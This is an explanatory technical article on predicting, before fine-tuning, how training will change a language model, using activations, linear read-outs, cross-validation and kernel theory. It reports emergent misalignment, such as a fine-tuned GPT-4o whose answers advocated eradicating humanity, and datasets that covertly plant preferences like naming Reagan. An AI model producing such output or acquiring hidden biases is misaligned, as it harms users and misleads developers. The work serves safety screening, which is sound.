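# Predicting a fine-tuned model's behaviour from activations recorded before training

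## The prediction task and its basic terms

A large language model is a neural network that produces text, and fine-tuning trains it further on new examples. Fine-tuning often changes more than developers intend. A model trained to write one kind of computer code may give different answers to questions that have nothing to do with code. Developers usually discover such side effects by training the model and then testing it. Researchers have recently studied how much of the outcome can be predicted before training from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes the training data or the test questions.

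### Inside the model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers in the larger open models, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the token's own vector and those of earlier tokens, then adds the update to the vector it received. This running total is called the residual stream. An activation is the vector a model computes at one layer for one token, and researchers usually take it from the residual stream. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final token to assign a probability to every possible next token.

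Qwen2.5-32B, an open model used in several of the experiments, has 64 layers, so a 20-token prompt yields 1,280 activations. Recording them takes one forward pass per text, which is a single run through the network that leaves its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) unchanged. Researchers then reduce the activations to one vector, called a summary, such as the last prompt token's activation at a single layer or the mean over all prompt tokens. A linear read-out computes a forecast as a weighted sum of the summary's entries.

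Models reach users in stages. Developers first train a network to predict the next token across a vast body of text, which gives a pretrained model: fluent, but inclined to continue a question instead of answering it. Instruction tuning, usually together with safety training, turns it into an instruct model that answers requests and declines some of them. Supervised fine-tuning can then continue from there. Given prompts *x* and desired answers *y*, it adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss

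L(θ) = −E[log p(y | x; θ)],

the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to the desired answers. The starting model is the model as it stands just before this step. In most of the work on harmful side effects it is an instruct model, though Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also recorded activations from its pretrained ancestor.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. For a *d* × *d* weight matrix W, LoRA uses W + sBA, where B is *d* × *r*, A is *r* × *d*, and *s* is a fixed scaling factor. Training changes only A and B. With *d* = 5,000 and *r* = 32, A and B together hold 320,000 numbers, about 1.3 per cent of the 25 million in W. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues used only LoRA and say that full fine-tuning still needs to be tested,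 so their results do not establish whether forecasts remain accurate under full fine-tuning.

### Inputs before training, outcome after it

Luo, Wang and Tang (2026), in *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction*, describe a fine-tuning task as a triple (M, D, A): a model, a dataset and a training algorithm. Running it produces a result R. They treat R as a random variable, because the order of the data and other chance elements of training can give the same configuration different outcomes. After a computing budget *c*, the forecaster has the information

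I_c = {X_s, X_d^(c)},

where X_s is everything available before training and X_d^(c) is whatever the run has revealed so far. Their framework allows a short stretch of training. The stricter task sets *c* = 0, which leaves the starting model, the dataset, the test prompts and any activations the starting model computes on them.

Fitting a read-out requires examples with known outcomes, which come from finished training runs. "Before training" therefore describes only when the activations used for the forecast are recorded.

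Some methods change the starting model's prompt or activations but still satisfy *c* = 0 because they don't update its weights. In *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) place training answers in the prompt as worked examples and record which internal features shift. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) add a dataset's mean activation to the model's own activations while it answers test questions.

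A more familiar kind of probing uses a model's activations to predict what that same model will do next. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026), a linear probe takes activations partway through a model's written reasoning and estimates how likely a given behaviour is in the rest of the output. It did much better than guessing the average. But there, the same weights produced both the activations and the behaviour. When activations are recorded before fine-tuning, an optimiser changes the weights before the behaviour occurs. A test prompt's activations contain no information about that change, because they are identical whether the next dataset contains insecure code or poetry.

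A different shortcut is to examine the model early in training. Dentan, Buscaldi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting memorization within Large Language Models fine-tuned for classification*, interrupt training once the median training loss has fallen by 95 per cent. They then measure how well the partly trained model's activations fit the labels and flag poorly fitting examples as likely to be memorised. The model has not yet memorised those examples, so there is still time to prevent it. *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025) looks for partial memorisation after each epoch, or pass through the data. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports above-chance prediction from very early checkpoints.

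All three use information that training creates. Luo and colleagues point out that watching a run can improve a forecast only if the run contains information about R that X_s lacks. A successful forecast from an early checkpoint therefore doesn't show how accurate a forecast from the starting model alone would have been.

### Emergent misalignment

The main test case is emergent misalignment, broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions for it. The harmful behaviour must increase on prompts outside the training domain, the harmful content must itself lie outside that domain, and the change must not be just a loss of competence. A model trained on bad medical advice counts as emergently misaligned if it starts recommending violence to someone who wants money quickly, but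 not if it only gives more bad medical advice, since that is what it was trained to do.

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect by training GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the dataset as 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each with an answer containing a security vulnerability. The resulting model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, and some of the answers advocated eradicating humanity.

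Models trained on this insecure code also tended to give incoherent answers, which makes it hard to distinguish harmful behaviour from a general loss of ability. Later researchers therefore built datasets of bad advice in ordinary prose. Of these, risky financial advice matters most for the prediction experiments. The version in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) has 6,000 examples with subtly reckless answers, such as putting the emergency fund into volatile assets, borrowing to speculate, or concentrating savings in one high-risk opportunity. In the *Persona Features* experiments, incorrect advice produced more misalignment than insecure code did, and subtly wrong answers produced slightly more than obviously wrong ones. The paper attributes the gap between advice and code to how its advice data was generated, so the gap is weak evidence that the domain itself makes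 a difference.

Emergent misalignment suits a forecasting study because the test questions share no subject with the training data and the damage varies between prompts. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues give scores for eight open-ended questions, each in three formats, before and after training a Qwen coding model on insecure code. On a harmlessness scale from 0 to 100, the starting model averaged 97 or more on all 24 versions. After training, the averages ranged from about 74 to almost 100. One version of a question about making a quick buck fell from 99.96 to 73.73, while the version of the same question requesting an answer in JSON, a structured data format, fell only from 98.17 to 96.59. The starting model's answers score almost the same on all these prompts, which is a good reason to look at its activations instead.

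### How a behaviour becomes a score

A model draws its answers at random from the probabilities it computes, so a single answer says little about its tendencies. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues sampled 50 or 100 answers to each question at temperature 1, a setting that leaves the model's probabilities as they are. A second language model, the judge, rated every answer from 0 to 100. The behaviour score for question *q* is then the average

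y_q = (1/n) Σ J(q, a_i),

where a_1 to a_n are the sampled answers and J is the judge's rating. Sampling noise remains in the average, and it limits how well any read-out can do.

What a judge's score measures depends on the judge's instructions. Under the harmlessness prompt used by Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, gibberish or an unhelpful reply is not harmful in itself. Their "aligned" prompt is for rating how well an answer fits human values, and the resulting score depends partly on coherence. If fine-tuning only makes a model's answers incoherent, the model could therefore keep a high harmlessness score while its alignment score falls. A read-out fitted to the alignment score might succeed by predicting which questions will get incoherent answers.

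Averages also hide how harm is distributed across answers. The ratings behind the 73.73 above had a standard deviation of 37 points, which suggests a mixture of harmless and very bad answers rather than a uniform drift towards mild harm. Other studies count bad answers instead. Domingues and colleagues discard answers with a coherence score of 50 or less and report the share of the rest that scores below 30 on a given behaviour. They average the judge's possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gives each, rather than taking a single rating. Simple preferences can be measured without a judge. For example, Wang and colleagues ask a model for its favourite animal and count how often it names the panda.

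These choices matter because the score is what the forecaster predicts. Domingues and colleagues find that two models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate can misbehave in very different ways, so someone who forecasts the rate accurately may still not know what kind of harm to expect.

### Three units of prediction

The unit of prediction is the item each forecast is about, which may be an evaluation prompt, a training text or a whole training run.

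When the unit of prediction is the evaluation prompt, the model and the dataset stay fixed, and the task is to predict which prompts the model will answer harmfully after training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues predict a harmlessness score for each of 320 questions from a harmfulness benchmark and 1,414 questions of the kind ordinary users ask.

When the unit of prediction is a whole training run, each dataset gets one forecast of how it will change the model. Wang and colleagues write this as P = Ψ(D, M), where the estimator Ψ takes a dataset D and a starting model M. Their datasets look innocuous even to human reviewers, but training on one of them raised the share of answers in which Qwen3-14B named Ronald Reagan as its favourite leader from 9.4 to 98.4 per cent. The forecaster has to predict that change before training, without also predicting it for an ordinary dataset.

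When the unit of prediction is a training text, the task is to predict which texts the model will memorise. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, call a text memorised if the trained model, given its first 50 tokens, reproduces the next 50 exactly. They study distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one's output probabilities. As in this task, they make their predictions before training, but they flag texts likely to be memorised using compressibility and measures taken from models' output probabilities rather than activations. Work on forecasting memorisation began before work on forecasting misalignment. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) described its contribution as first steps, and *Position* (2026) still listed the problem as open.

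Success with one unit does not carry over to another, because what varies depends on the unit. Among prompts within one run, the dataset is constant, so a read-out can learn which questions are fragile and rank them well without containing any information about whether another dataset would do harm. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues make a related point about their own results. If the starting model determined everything, each question would get nearly the same score whichever narrow dataset the model was fine-tuned on, and it does not.

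A correct forecast for a dataset does not show which of its texts are responsible for the predicted behaviour. Wang and colleagues average activations over the dataset and leave the scoring of individual examples to future work. They expect a mixture of biased and normal examples to be harder than the uniformly biased sets they tested.

Memorisation is also difficult to predict because it depends on the model family. Borkar and colleagues trained models from three families on the same data and found no overlap in what they memorised, although largely the same texts were compressible for all three. A list of texts that one family is likely to memorise would therefore be useless for another.

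Prompt-level and run-level predictions also differ statistically, because one training run supplies 1,414 prompt scores but only one run-level outcome. Memorised texts are rare. In Borkar and colleagues' main experiment, an ordinarily fine-tuned model memorised 0.17 per cent of its training texts, so a forecast that it would memorise none would be right for 99.8 per cent of them without identifying any that were memorised.

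### What a forecast would be for

The most direct use of these forecasts is screening data. A developer who has bought, scraped or generated a dataset could test it against the starting model and decide not to train on it if the forecast looks bad. This matters most when reading the data does not reveal the problem. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, neither keyword filters nor GPT-4o acting as a reviewer detected the biased datasets. With forecasts for individual texts, an engineer whose training set contains private records could remove or anonymise only the few that the model is likely to memorise.

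The other use is saving computation. Luo and colleagues consider a developer who wants to know which of many possible training configurations are worth the computation. For one of the panda datasets, Wang and colleagues report that their forecast on Qwen3-14B took 449 seconds of processor time, compared with 2,519 seconds for the LoRA training it replaces.

Prompt-level forecasts come from a read-out fitted to a trained model's scores, so the training run has to happen first. The forecasts then only make it easier to estimate the scores of prompts not yet tested. To avoid the next training run, the same read-out would have to work on a dataset it was never fitted to.

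## Activation summaries and linear read-outs

A linear read-out needs the same number of inputs for every item, but a 20-token prompt produces 20 activation vectors per layer and a 200-token prompt produces 200. A summary reduces either set to one vector of fixed length. The choice of summary matters because the read-out can only use information that the summary keeps.

### Last token and mean

Let h_t(x) be the residual-stream vector at token *t* of a text *x* with *T* tokens, recorded at one layer. It has *d* entries, about 5,000 in Qwen2.5-32B. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, a study of whether probes can tell that a model saw benchmark questions during training, defines the two most common summaries as

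last(x) = h_T(x)

mean(x) = (1/T) Σ_t h_t(x).

The model predicts the first token of its answer at the last prompt token, where its layers can draw on information from the whole prompt. In a chat model this token is usually formatting, because developers wrap each request in a template that ends by marking the start of the assistant's turn. Every prompt therefore ends with the same few tokens, and before the first layer the vector at the last position is identical for all prompts. Any later differences at that position must come from earlier tokens. The mean differs between prompts even before the first layer, but there it reflects which tokens occur and, as Braun points out, contains nothing the model has computed.

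Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, use activations to predict, before a model starts writing, whether it will solve a maths or coding problem. They try probes at each of the last few template tokens and report that the probes are sensitive to the position.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues record activations only on the prompt, and Braun insists on the same rule. Activations computed over a correct answer partly reflect how well the model handles the question, so a read-out may detect that competence instead of the property under study.

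### When averaging helps

Suppose one direction in activation space carries information about the outcome. A prompt has 20 tokens, and each token's activation along that direction includes independent noise with a standard deviation of 1.

If 20 tokens each have independent noise of size 1 and only the last token carries a signal, of size 2, the last-token summary has a signal-to-noise ratio of 2. Averaging over all 20 tokens reduces the signal to 2/20 = 0.1 and the noise to 1/√20 ≈ 0.22, so the mean has a ratio of about 0.45.

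If every token carries a signal of 0.5, the last token's signal-to-noise ratio is 0.5. Averaging leaves the signal at 0.5 but still reduces the noise to 0.22, so the mean's ratio is about 2.2. In general, the mean has the higher ratio when the sum of all the tokens' signals is more than √T times the last token's signal. For this prompt, √T is about 4.5.

Assuming independent noise is likely to overstate the benefit of averaging, because each token's vector depends on the tokens before it. If the noise at any two tokens has a correlation of 0.5, the noise in the mean of 20 tokens has a standard deviation of √((1 + 19 × 0.5)/20), or 0.72, so averaging reduces the noise much less than it would if the noise were independent.

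| Signal | Last token | Mean, independent noise | Mean, noise correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 on the last token only | 2 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 on every token | 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.69 |

Prompt length also affects how much a signal on one token contributes to the mean. A signal of 2 on the last token adds 0.1 to the mean of a 20-token prompt but 0.01 to that of a 200-token prompt. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues warn that averaging can dilute a signal. They tried both summaries, and neither was better in every experiment.

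### Summarising a whole dataset

To describe a dataset D of *n* training examples, Wang and colleagues run the starting model on each example, take the activation at its final token and average:

s(D) = (1/n) Σ_i last(x_i).

They compute this separately at each layer, which gives one vector per layer for the entire dataset.

Averaging discards information about how the examples vary. If half the examples lie at +4 along some direction and half at −4, the mean is zero, the same as if every example lay at zero. If one example in ten carries a signal, the mean moves by a tenth of that signal. Much of s(D) would also be the same for any text in the same language and format, so it has little to do with what makes the dataset unusual.

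Subtracting one group's mean from another's removes this shared part:

δ = μ⁺ − μ⁻.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) computes δ from two groups of examples, one with a behaviour and one without. It notes that when the examples come in matched pairs, the subtraction cancels whatever each pair has in common. For a forecast, the two groups might be a suspect dataset and an ordinary one with the same prompts. They could also be the prompts that a fine-tuned model later answered harmfully and those it answered harmlessly, with activations for both taken from the model before fine-tuning.

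A large δ is weak evidence that the groups differ. Suppose each group has 100 examples, and each of 5,000 coordinates has a standard deviation of σ across examples. Even if the two groups are random halves of the same data, chance gives each coordinate of δ a standard deviation of σ√(2/100), or 0.14σ, which makes δ about 10σ long.

### Squared projections on random directions

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues fit their read-outs to a summary of the summary. They start with a prompt's last-token or mean activation *a*, draw 150 random directions d_1 to d_150, and compute

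z_j = (a · d_j)².

Projecting the activations onto 150 random directions replaces thousands of coordinates with 150 features. Because the directions are random, nobody has tuned them to the scores. The drawback is that a random direction in 5,000 dimensions has a typical cosine of only 1/√5,000, or 0.014, with any particular direction. If the relevant information lies along one direction, each of the 150 features captures it only weakly.

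Squaring also discards the sign, so projections of +3 and −3 both become 9. If prompts that later lead to harmful answers project at +3 and the others at −3, the squared feature cannot separate them. The squared feature does help if the harmful cases lie at both extremes and the harmless ones near zero, because no weight on the raw projection could separate them.

The weighted sum of these features is

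Σ_j w_j (a · d_j)² = aᵀ(Σ_j w_j d_j d_jᵀ)a,

which is linear in the features but quadratic in the activation, and has the same value for *a* and −*a*.

In practice, squaring may only partly remove the sign, because activations need not be centred on zero. For example, if the average projection is 10, prompts that deviate from it by +3 and −3 have projections of 13 and 7, which square to 169 and 49. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues describe the features as variance captured along each direction, but their formula doesn't subtract a mean, so a read-out could distinguish such deviations.

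The read-out could also use a much cruder signal, the size of the activation regardless of its direction. The sum of squared projections on many random directions is a good estimate of the activation's squared length, so a read-out with roughly equal weights would be predicting harm from that length. A good score with these features therefore does not distinguish between the two explanations.

### Why a read-out needs a penalty

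Put the features in a table X with one row per item and *p* columns, and put the behaviour scores in a list *y*. A linear read-out predicts

ŷ = b + Xw,

where *w* holds one weight per feature and *b* is a constant. Ordinary least squares chooses the weights that minimise the sum of squared errors, ‖y − ŷ‖².

With 320 prompts and 5,000 raw coordinates, this breaks down because there are far more unknown weights than scores to constrain them. Infinitely many sets of weights will normally reproduce all 320 scores exactly. The same would be true if the scores were random numbers, so the fit to the training items is worthless as evidence. Geneticists meet the same problem when they measure far more genes than they have patients, an example *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) uses to introduce penalised regression. A penalty supplies the assumption about the weights that *A study on tuning parameter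 selection for the high-dimensional lasso* (2016) says is required to estimate a linear model with more features than observations.

**Ridge regression** assumes that the weights are small. It minimises

‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖²,

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. (This form assumes centred data; the constant *b* usually carries no penalty.) The solution has an exact formula, w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy, and adding λ to the diagonal makes the matrix invertible even when features outnumber prompts.

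Ridge regression shrinks estimates most along directions in which the features vary least. Along a direction in which the features have a total squared spread of s², it multiplies the least-squares estimate by s²/(s² + λ). With λ = 100, a direction with s² = 900 keeps 90 per cent of its estimate and one with s² = 25 keeps 20 per cent. Ridge therefore relies mainly on directions in which the prompts differ a lot. This is a sensible default, but it weakens a signal that lies along directions in which the prompts barely vary.

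**Lasso** assumes that most weights are zero. It minimises

½‖y − Xw‖² + λ Σ_j |w_j|.

The two penalties have different effects because they behave differently near zero. The squared penalty almost vanishes as a weight gets small, so setting that weight to zero barely reduces it further. The absolute-value penalty keeps falling at the same rate down to zero. When the features are uncorrelated, lasso subtracts a fixed amount from the size of each least-squares weight and stops at zero. If that amount is 0.5, weights of 2.0 and 0.3 become 1.5 and 0, whereas a ridge penalty that halves them leaves 1.0 and 0.15. Lasso has no general closed-form solution, so software finds the weights iteratively. Raising λ tends to set more weights to zero, though *On estimating covariances between many assets with histories of highly variable length* (2007) notes that the number need not rise at every step.

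Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues use lasso on their 150 squared projections. They have more prompts (320 or 1,414) than features, so the random projection already provides much of the regularisation that a penalty would. Each random direction mixes all the original activation dimensions, so there is no obvious reason to expect only a few directions to matter. Lasso can still predict well, but the set of directions it keeps has no meaning of its own.

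**Logistic regression** predicts a class, such as harmful or harmless, through a probability:

p_i = 1/(1 + e^−(b + w·z_i)).

With class c_i equal to 1 or 0, it minimises

−Σ_i [c_i log p_i + (1 − c_i) log(1 − p_i)] + λ‖w‖².

The last term is a penalty that stops the weights from growing without limit. When features greatly outnumber prompts, some flat boundary will normally separate the two classes perfectly, and doubling the weights then always raises the probabilities of the correct classes. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* sets λ to 10, following an earlier study. The strength of the penalty at that value depends on whether the software sums the errors over items or averages them.

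The choice between these methods usually depends on the form of the score. Lugoloobi and colleagues use ridge regression for success rates and logistic regression for pass-or-fail results. Ridge or lasso suits an average harmlessness score between 0 and 100. Converting that average into a class requires a cut-off, and a cut-off at 30 would put scores of 31 and 99 in the same class.

### The difference of means as a read-out

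The vector δ = μ⁺ − μ⁻ can also serve as the weights of a linear classifier, which gives each new activation *a* the score δ · a and assigns a class by comparing that score with a threshold. Computing δ takes two averages and a subtraction, so there is no loss to minimise and no regularisation penalty to set.

The difference of means, δ, is closely related to ridge regression. As the ridge penalty λ becomes very large, the weights shrink towards zero and their direction approaches that of Xᵀy. For centred features and two classes, this is the direction of δ. The difference of means therefore behaves like ridge with an extreme penalty, so it ignores correlations between features and has little capacity to overfit.

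Ignoring correlations can reduce accuracy. Suppose feature A contains the signal plus noise, and feature B contains only that noise. The group means differ only on A, so δ gives B no weight. A regression gives B a negative weight, which cancels the noise in A and improves the prediction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes more generally that logistic regression uses every training activation, while δ depends only on the two class means, so logistic regression can separate classes that δ separates poorly.

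But the regression's weight vector then no longer points in the direction in which the groups differ. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) treats this as a defect of logistic regression when the aim is to find the direction a model uses to represent whether a statement is true. In the paper's experiments, the difference of means classified statements about as accurately as logistic regression, and the directions it found had more influence on the model's outputs. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) also classified true and false statements and found logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, another method that fits a flat boundary, the most accurate. The difference of means did reasonably well, and small neural networks did worse than the two leading methods.

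For forecasting, a penalised regression is a better first choice when only accuracy matters and there are enough items to fit it. The difference of means is a good option when there are few items, or when researchers plan to add the resulting direction to a model's activations and observe the effect.

### Standardising the features

A penalty on the weights makes the result depend on the features' units. If one feature is ten times larger than another, the read-out needs only a tenth of the weight to get the same effect, so the penalty is smaller. Squaring the projections makes this worse, because a tenfold difference in scale becomes a hundredfold difference. Researchers usually correct for scale by standardising, which means subtracting each feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. *lassopack* (2019), which describes software for penalised regression, recommends adjusting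 for uneven variance with both ridge and lasso.

The means and standard deviations must come from the training items alone. Moscovich and Rosset (2019), in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing*, set out the order of work. First compute the mean m_train and standard deviation s_train on the training items. Then transform those items with

z = (x − m_train)/s_train

and fit the read-out. Finally, apply the same transformation to the held-out items, without recalculating anything, and score the predictions.

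Many researchers standardise the whole dataset before cross-validation because standardising doesn't use the behaviour scores and so seems harmless. Moscovich and Rosset found 20 articles in *Science* over 18 months that used cross-validated prediction. Seven had transformed the whole dataset first, two of them by standardising it. This can bias the estimated accuracy in either direction. In a lasso simulation with five features, rescaling all the data together made the read-out look worse than it was, but the same pattern did not hold with 10,000 features. For a fixed number of features, the bias in their examples disappears as the number of items grows. With hundreds of prompts, the error from standardising alone is probably small, but activation features can outnumber prompts many times over, and computing the scaling from the training folds alone takes almost no extra computation.

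As a check, Braun suggests assigning the class labels at random and running the whole analysis. If it still predicts better than chance, information is leaking, usually through the standardisation or the way the items were split.

### Cross-validation, R² and RMSE

In *k*-fold cross-validation, the analyst divides the items into *k* equal parts, or folds. The analyst fits the read-out to all but one fold, uses it to predict the scores in the remaining fold, and repeats this until each fold has been held out once. With 320 prompts and five folds, the analyst fits each read-out to 256 prompts and predicts the scores of the other 64. Each prompt's prediction therefore comes from a read-out fitted without that prompt's score.

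This gives a fair estimate only if λ and the other settings are fixed in advance or chosen using only the training folds (nested cross-validation).

The usual measure of accuracy for numerical scores is

R² = 1 − Σ(y_i − ŷ_i)² / Σ(y_i − ȳ)²,

where ȳ is the mean score. Perfect predictions give 1, and predicting ȳ for everything gives 0. On held-out items R² can be negative, since nothing prevents a read-out from doing worse than the mean.

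The root mean squared error,

RMSE = √((1/n) Σ(y_i − ŷ_i)²),

is in the same units as the scores. It needs a baseline, and the natural one is the RMSE from predicting the training mean for every held-out item. The two measures are nearly equivalent, because R² is approximately 1 − (RMSE/baseline RMSE)², but they can leave very different impressions. Suppose harmlessness scores have a baseline RMSE of 25 points and the read-out reduces it to 20. R² is then 1 − 0.64, or 0.36. The read-out explains 36 per cent of the variation, yet its typical error is only a fifth smaller than that of a constant guess.

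Sampling noise limits the R² a read-out can reach. Ratings between 0 and 100 cannot have a standard deviation above 50, so the average of 50 independently sampled answers has a noise variance of at most 50²/50, or 50. If the prompts' scores have a standard deviation of 25, close to the spread in the regression experiments of Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, their total variance is 625. Noise then accounts for at most 8 per cent of the variance, and a perfect read-out could reach an R² of at least 0.92. An R² of 0.4 under those conditions falls short of that for other reasons. The activations may never have contained the information, the summary may have lost it, or the relationship may not be linear.

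Some uses of a forecast require only that it rank cases correctly. Lugoloobi and colleagues score their success-rate forecasts with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 whenever the predicted ranking is correct, even if every predicted value is too high. When predicting classes, they use AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

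### The permutation p-value

A positive R² can still be luck, especially with few items. A permutation test estimates how often luck would do as well. The analyst shuffles the behaviour scores among the prompts, which breaks any link with the activations, then repeats the fitting and cross-validation and records the new R². After *m* shuffles, *b* of them will have matched or beaten the real result. The p-value is

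p = (1 + b)/(1 + m).

The more obvious formula, b/m, is wrong because it can give a p-value of zero. If activations and scores are unrelated, the real arrangement is equally likely to take any rank among the m + 1 results, so it comes first with probability 1/(m + 1). Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, give the example of a study of 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each. Even if no gene had any effect, b/m would give about 30 genes a p-value of exactly zero, and no correction for multiple testing could remove them. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves the conditions under which the corrected formula, (b + 1)/(m + 1), is exact. When the same shuffle can come up twice, the formula slightly overstates p, but with 320 prompts there are so many possible orders that the difference is negligible.

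With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or 0.00498. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues got this value for every read-out they tested, because none of the shuffles did as well. The p-values therefore cannot be used to rank the read-outs, although some were far more accurate than others. A lower p-value would require more shuffles.

The shuffled R² values were slightly below zero, as expected. Shuffling leaves no real relationship for lasso to fit, so it tends to set all its weights to zero and predict the training mean. The mean of a held-out fold always differs a little from the training mean. With five folds of 64 prompts, that difference alone gives an average per-fold R² of about −0.02. The reported shuffled scores for 320 prompts ranged from roughly −0.03 to −0.01.

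A permutation test has to refit the read-out after each shuffle. Braun compared this with a shortcut that keeps the fitted read-out and only resamples the items, which leaves out the variation that comes from fitting the weights. In simulations with no real effect and a nominal error rate of 5 per cent, the shortcut gave false positives up to 9 per cent of the time, compared with 2 to 2.5 per cent for permutation with refitting.

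Refitting ridge regression with a fixed λ takes little compute, because its held-out predictions are a fixed matrix multiplied by the list of scores. The matrix depends only on the features and the folds, so the analyst can compute it once and multiply it by each shuffled list. Lasso and logistic regression need a new fit for every fold of every shuffle.

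## Theory: why activations before training could predict its effects

The effects of training can be predicted from the starting model only if something measurable before training determines them. A few lines of algebra show what this is for a very simple network.

### One training step on a linear output layer

Let h(x) be the activation a model computes for input *x* just before its output layer, and suppose the output is a single number,

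f(x) = w · h(x).

Training changes only *w*. There are *n* training examples x_i with targets y_i, and the model's error on each one is e_i = y_i − f(x_i). The squared-error loss and its gradient are

L = (1/2n) Σ e_i²

∇L = −(1/n) Σ e_i h(x_i).

One step of gradient descent with learning rate η moves *w* against the gradient, which adds η*m* to it, where

m = (1/n) Σ e_i h(x_i).

The output on a new input *x* therefore changes by

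Δf(x) = η h(x) · m.

Everything on the right-hand side is available before the step. The vector *m* is the mean of the training activations, each weighted by the model's error on that example, so examples the model already gets right contribute nothing.

The plain mean of the activations, h̄, leaves out those weights. Splitting each error into the average error ē and a deviation from it gives

m = ē h̄ + (1/n) Σ (e_i − ē)(h(x_i) − h̄).

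The second term is the covariance between errors and activations. It is zero if the errors are all equal or uncorrelated with the activations, and the plain mean can replace *m* only in that case. Even then, ē determines the sign and size of the effect. The size doesn't affect how prompts rank within one run, because ē is the same for all of them, but it does affect comparisons between datasets, since each has its own average error.

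Suppose two training examples have activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) and errors +1 and −1. Then *m* is (0.5, −0.5). For two test inputs with the same activations, the first output rises by 0.5η and the second falls by 0.5η. The plain mean is (0.5, 0.5), so it predicts the same change for both. Even when the errors don't cancel, as with +3 and +1, the plain mean predicts equal changes, although the first output rises three times as much as the second.

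The formula also explains why a read-out fitted to a finished run doesn't need the errors. Δf(x) is a weighted sum of the entries of h(x), with weights η*m*, and a regression on enough prompts can estimate those weights from the scores. If training changes only *w*, the output remains linear in h(x) after any number of steps. But another dataset has a different *m*, and so different weights, so the derivation gives no reason to expect the read-out to transfer. The derivation also gives more direct support for using raw activations than for using squared projections, which discard the sign that Δf(x) depends on.

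### Errors in a language model

A language model computes its next-token probabilities from logits, one number for each token in its vocabulary. Under the usual training loss, the error at each position is a vector with one entry per token. Each entry is 1 for the correct token or 0 for any other, minus the token's predicted probability. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.95, the error on that token is 0.05. If it gives 0.05, the error is 0.95, or 19 times as large.

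In a dataset of reckless financial advice, the model probably predicts most tokens well, because they are ordinary English. The few tokens that make the advice reckless are likely to have much larger errors, yet a plain mean weights every token equally. Weighting tokens by error needs little extra computation, because the forward pass that produces the activations also produces the predicted probabilities. But it makes *m* larger, since *m* is now a matrix with one column per vocabulary token.

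*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses a more general formula from Ren and Sutherland for the effect of one training step. The change in log-probabilities on a test prompt is the product of the learning rate η, a similarity between the test prompt and the training example, the error on that example, and a factor that converts logits into log-probabilities, plus a remainder of order η². The paper applies the formula only to the first token of the answer, citing earlier evidence that this token largely determines whether the answer is safe. This is a theoretical reason to summarise a prompt by the activations at its last token, where the model predicts the first token of the answer.

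### The kernel view: gradients in place of activations

Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights throughout the network. For a small change from the starting weights θ_0 to θ, a first-order approximation gives

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ_0) + ∇f(x; θ_0) · (θ − θ_0).

Substituting one gradient step gives

Δf(x) ≈ (η/n) Σ e_i K(x, x_i)

K(x, x') = ∇f(x; θ_0) · ∇f(x'; θ_0).

K is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how similarly the model's outputs on two inputs depend on the weights. The formula is the same as before, except that gradients replace activations. If only the output layer trains, the gradient is h(x) and the two formulas are identical.

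Activations still matter when every layer trains. For a weight matrix inside the network, the gradient at one token is the product of two vectors: the activation *a* that enters the matrix and a backward vector *b*, which measures how the final output depends on what the matrix computes there. The matrix's contribution to the kernel is

Σ_s Σ_t (b_s · b'_t)(a_s · a'_t),

where *s* runs over the tokens of one text and *t* over those of the other. Two texts with similar activations affect each other strongly only if their backward vectors also agree. If the backward vectors point in opposite directions, training on one text pushes the output on the other the opposite way.

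This sum also shows when the common summaries lose no relevant information. The mean activation and the text's length are enough if *b* is the same at every token of a text, and the last-token activation is enough if *b* is zero everywhere except at the last token. Real networks are unlikely to meet either condition exactly, but activation overlap may still be a useful approximation. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues find that activation overlap at the last prompt token correlates with the similarity of later activation shifts.

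### When the approximation held

The kernel formula describes a whole training run only if the outputs follow the first-order approximation and the gradients stay close to their starting values. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, call this combination kernel behaviour. They tested for it in RoBERTa-base, a small model that fills in missing words, on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 training examples per label. For comparison, they solved each task by kernel regression, which uses the starting model's gradients as fixed features.

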